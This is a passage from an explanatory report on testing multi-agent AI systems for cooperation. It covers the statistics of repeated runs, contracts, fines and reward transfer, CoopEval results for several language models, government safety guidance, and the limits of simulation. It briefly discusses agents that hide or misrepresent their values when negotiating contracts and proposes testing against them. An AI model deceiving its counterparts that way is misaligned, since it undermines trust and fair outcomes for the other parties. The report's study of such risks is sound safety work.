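| 100 | Less than 0.01% | 3% |

Each setting in CIVA's mixed populations was run three times, but a design that fails more often than it works could still succeed in all three runs.

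Measuring how often each outcome occurs takes more runs. If 10 of 20 runs end in cooperation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 72 per cent. With 50 of 100, the range narrows to 40 to 60 per cent.

What counts as a run depends on what the designer will deploy. Testing one trained group for 80 episodes, as the Melting Pot contest did with most entries, shows how reliable those policies are, but not whether training the same design again would produce a similar group. If the agents will keep learning after deployment, each run has to include that learning.

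Ordinary runs are an inefficient way to find rare failures. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* recommends deliberately causing trouble, such as by adding a malfunctioning agent or interrupting communication. This can show what a failure would look like, but not how often it would happen on its own.

The designer should report every run separately, because an average can hide an occasional collapse. Each run's report should include the equality score, the worst-off agent's return, and agents' total rewards next to their game rewards. Any losses to customers or other outsiders need a separate measure.

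### Changing the rules instead of the agents

When a test reveals a problem, the designer may be unable to change the agents' values, especially if other companies built some of the agents. The designer may still be able to change the rules of the game.

One option is for agents to commit to giving away part of their future rewards, as in Willis and colleagues' experiments. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) also covers arrangements in which agents give away different shares. With a suitable arrangement, adding players doesn't necessarily make a dilemma harder to resolve.

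Agents can also pay each other for specific actions. In *History Matters* (2026), two Q-learners alternated in having the chance to help each other. They learned not to help when each received only its own reward, but helped at every opportunity once they could transfer money. Their rewards were symmetric, so this doesn't show that payments work between agents with different values.

A contract makes payments between agents binding. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) proved in *Get It in Writing* that contracts lead selfish agents to the best outcome for the group in every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats, provided the agents can see the full state of the game and have a rich enough range of contracts to choose from.

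Differences in agents' values affect both whether a contract works and whether agents accept it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, suppose a contract requires a player who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2. Both players then get 3 if both cooperate, 2 if only one does and 1 if neither does. Cooperating raises both players' payoffs by 1 whatever the other does, so it is the best choice at any SVO angle from 0° to 90°. Inequity-averse agents will also cooperate, because the two players' payoffs are always equal.

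But the contract has no effect on an agent that is rewarded for defecting and ignores its game reward, like Tennant and colleagues' aggressive agent. A selfish agent might also refuse to sign. If its partner is a norm-follower that always cooperates, the selfish agent earns 4 per game without the contract and at most 3 with it.

A fine for defecting has similar limits. In this game, any fine above 1 makes a selfish agent cooperate. If the rules impose the fine automatically, no agent has to be envious enough to punish defectors. But unlike a contract payment, a fine takes reward out of the group.

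*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of such rules. Six language models played four social dilemmas in every possible combination, three times each. The table shows the models' average payoff, scaled so that 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rule | How it works | Average payoff |
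|---|---|---|
| None | One game, with no further rules | 7% |
| Reputation | Partners change each round, and agents see their past moves | 23–32% |
| Repetition | The same partners usually play again | 59% |
| Mediation | Agents can let a mediator with a public plan choose for them | 70% |
| Contract | Agents agree on payments that depend on their moves | 80% |

In theory, all four rules can sustain full cooperation. Reputation worked poorly partly because the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Adding information about their partners' earlier partners lowered the average from 32 to 23 per cent.

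Contracts produced the highest average payoff, but the models didn't share the benefits equally. Gemini 3 Flash, used without reasoning, earned 114 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56 per cent and GPT-4o 45 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

They also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, average payoffs rose to about 99 or 100 per cent, but the switching also removed some models from the population. In one example with contracts, three of the six models eventually lost out to the others, so the near-complete cooperation was among a less varied group than the one at the start. The researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, so the results show that contracts can work across different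 models, but not whether they work when models are assigned different values.

Contracts can also reduce inequality between agents of different ability. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) trained a manager to choose what share of their earnings two agents could keep. The manager didn't know how skilled each agent was and had to offer both the same terms. When the researchers penalised the manager for unequal outcomes, the equality score in a coin-collecting game reached 0.992, compared with 0.947 for a fixed share, and the total didn't fall. In a more complex game, the version with the highest total was no more equal than the fixed share, and its results varied widely across the five random seeds.

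Agents that negotiate their own contracts may have reason to hide what they value. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) gives the example of someone who would gladly trade ten oranges for an apple but pretends to want it less so they can trade only five. Tests of contracts should therefore include agents that misrepresent their preferences.

### What public bodies recommend

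Official guidance increasingly recommends testing the whole group. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) do so in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department published under the name of its AI Safety Institute. The report doesn't commit the government to any action.

Reid and colleagues recommend that an organisation that controls all the agents start testing in an isolated environment with few agents and few possible actions, and add more as confidence grows. They also recommend introducing faults, such as missing agents or corrupted messages, to see whether the group contains the damage or makes it worse.

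When agents from several organisations interact, no single organisation can test the whole group. Reid and colleagues propose agreements that require every participant to join tests in a shared environment. If that isn't possible, an organisation can simulate its partners, for example with copies of its own agent, though they warn that this is less realistic. Identical copies would share the original's values, so they would reveal little about how it behaves in a mixed population. On the open internet, where an agent may meet anyone, Reid and colleagues advise treating every stranger as potentially hostile.

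*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing a system, based on its autonomy, its capabilities and the sensitivity of its field. It lists interactions between agents as one source of unexpected behaviour, and says that testing and deployment have fewer established technical practices than other stages of a system's life.

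Google DeepMind has contributed some of the main public tests. Its researchers created Melting Pot and helped run the Concordia contest, which the company also sponsored. But Tewolde and colleagues identified only two multi-agent benchmarks among the hundreds that popular leaderboards tracked in April 2026.

### Can a small simulation predict an open deployment?

A common objection to these methods is that a small game has little in common with the open world. Agents in a simulation have fewer possible actions, deal with tidier information and interact for less time. An agent that is greedy in the Prisoner's Dilemma may not be greedy in a real negotiation. Reid and colleagues acknowledge a wide gap between what existing tests measure and what happens after deployment.

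*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* recommends testing in four stages: simple simulations, isolated tests under realistic conditions, a limited pilot and full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage don't fit those of the previous one, the designer should find out why before continuing. According to the paper, adding detail to a simulation doesn't necessarily help, because the simulation may look more like real systems in general while becoming harder to match to any particular one. Pilots can also mislead, because closer human supervision may hide coordination problems that appear later.

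The same report suggests multiplying a simulation's failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. This doesn't work if the designer has seen no failures, since any multiple of zero is zero. A more cautious method is to multiply the highest plausible failure rate. After 29 runs without a collapse, that rate is about 10 per cent, so a safety factor of 3 would give 30 per cent.

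No safety factor can account for behaviour that the simulation makes impossible. When Tennant and colleagues assigned partners to their norm-followers, the agents could not seek out defectors, however often the experiment was repeated. A failure in a small simulation is therefore often more informative than a success, because it reveals a mechanism that the designer can look for in the real system. If the designer later lets agents choose their partners, or changes the values of even one agent, the earlier successes no longer show that the group is safe.
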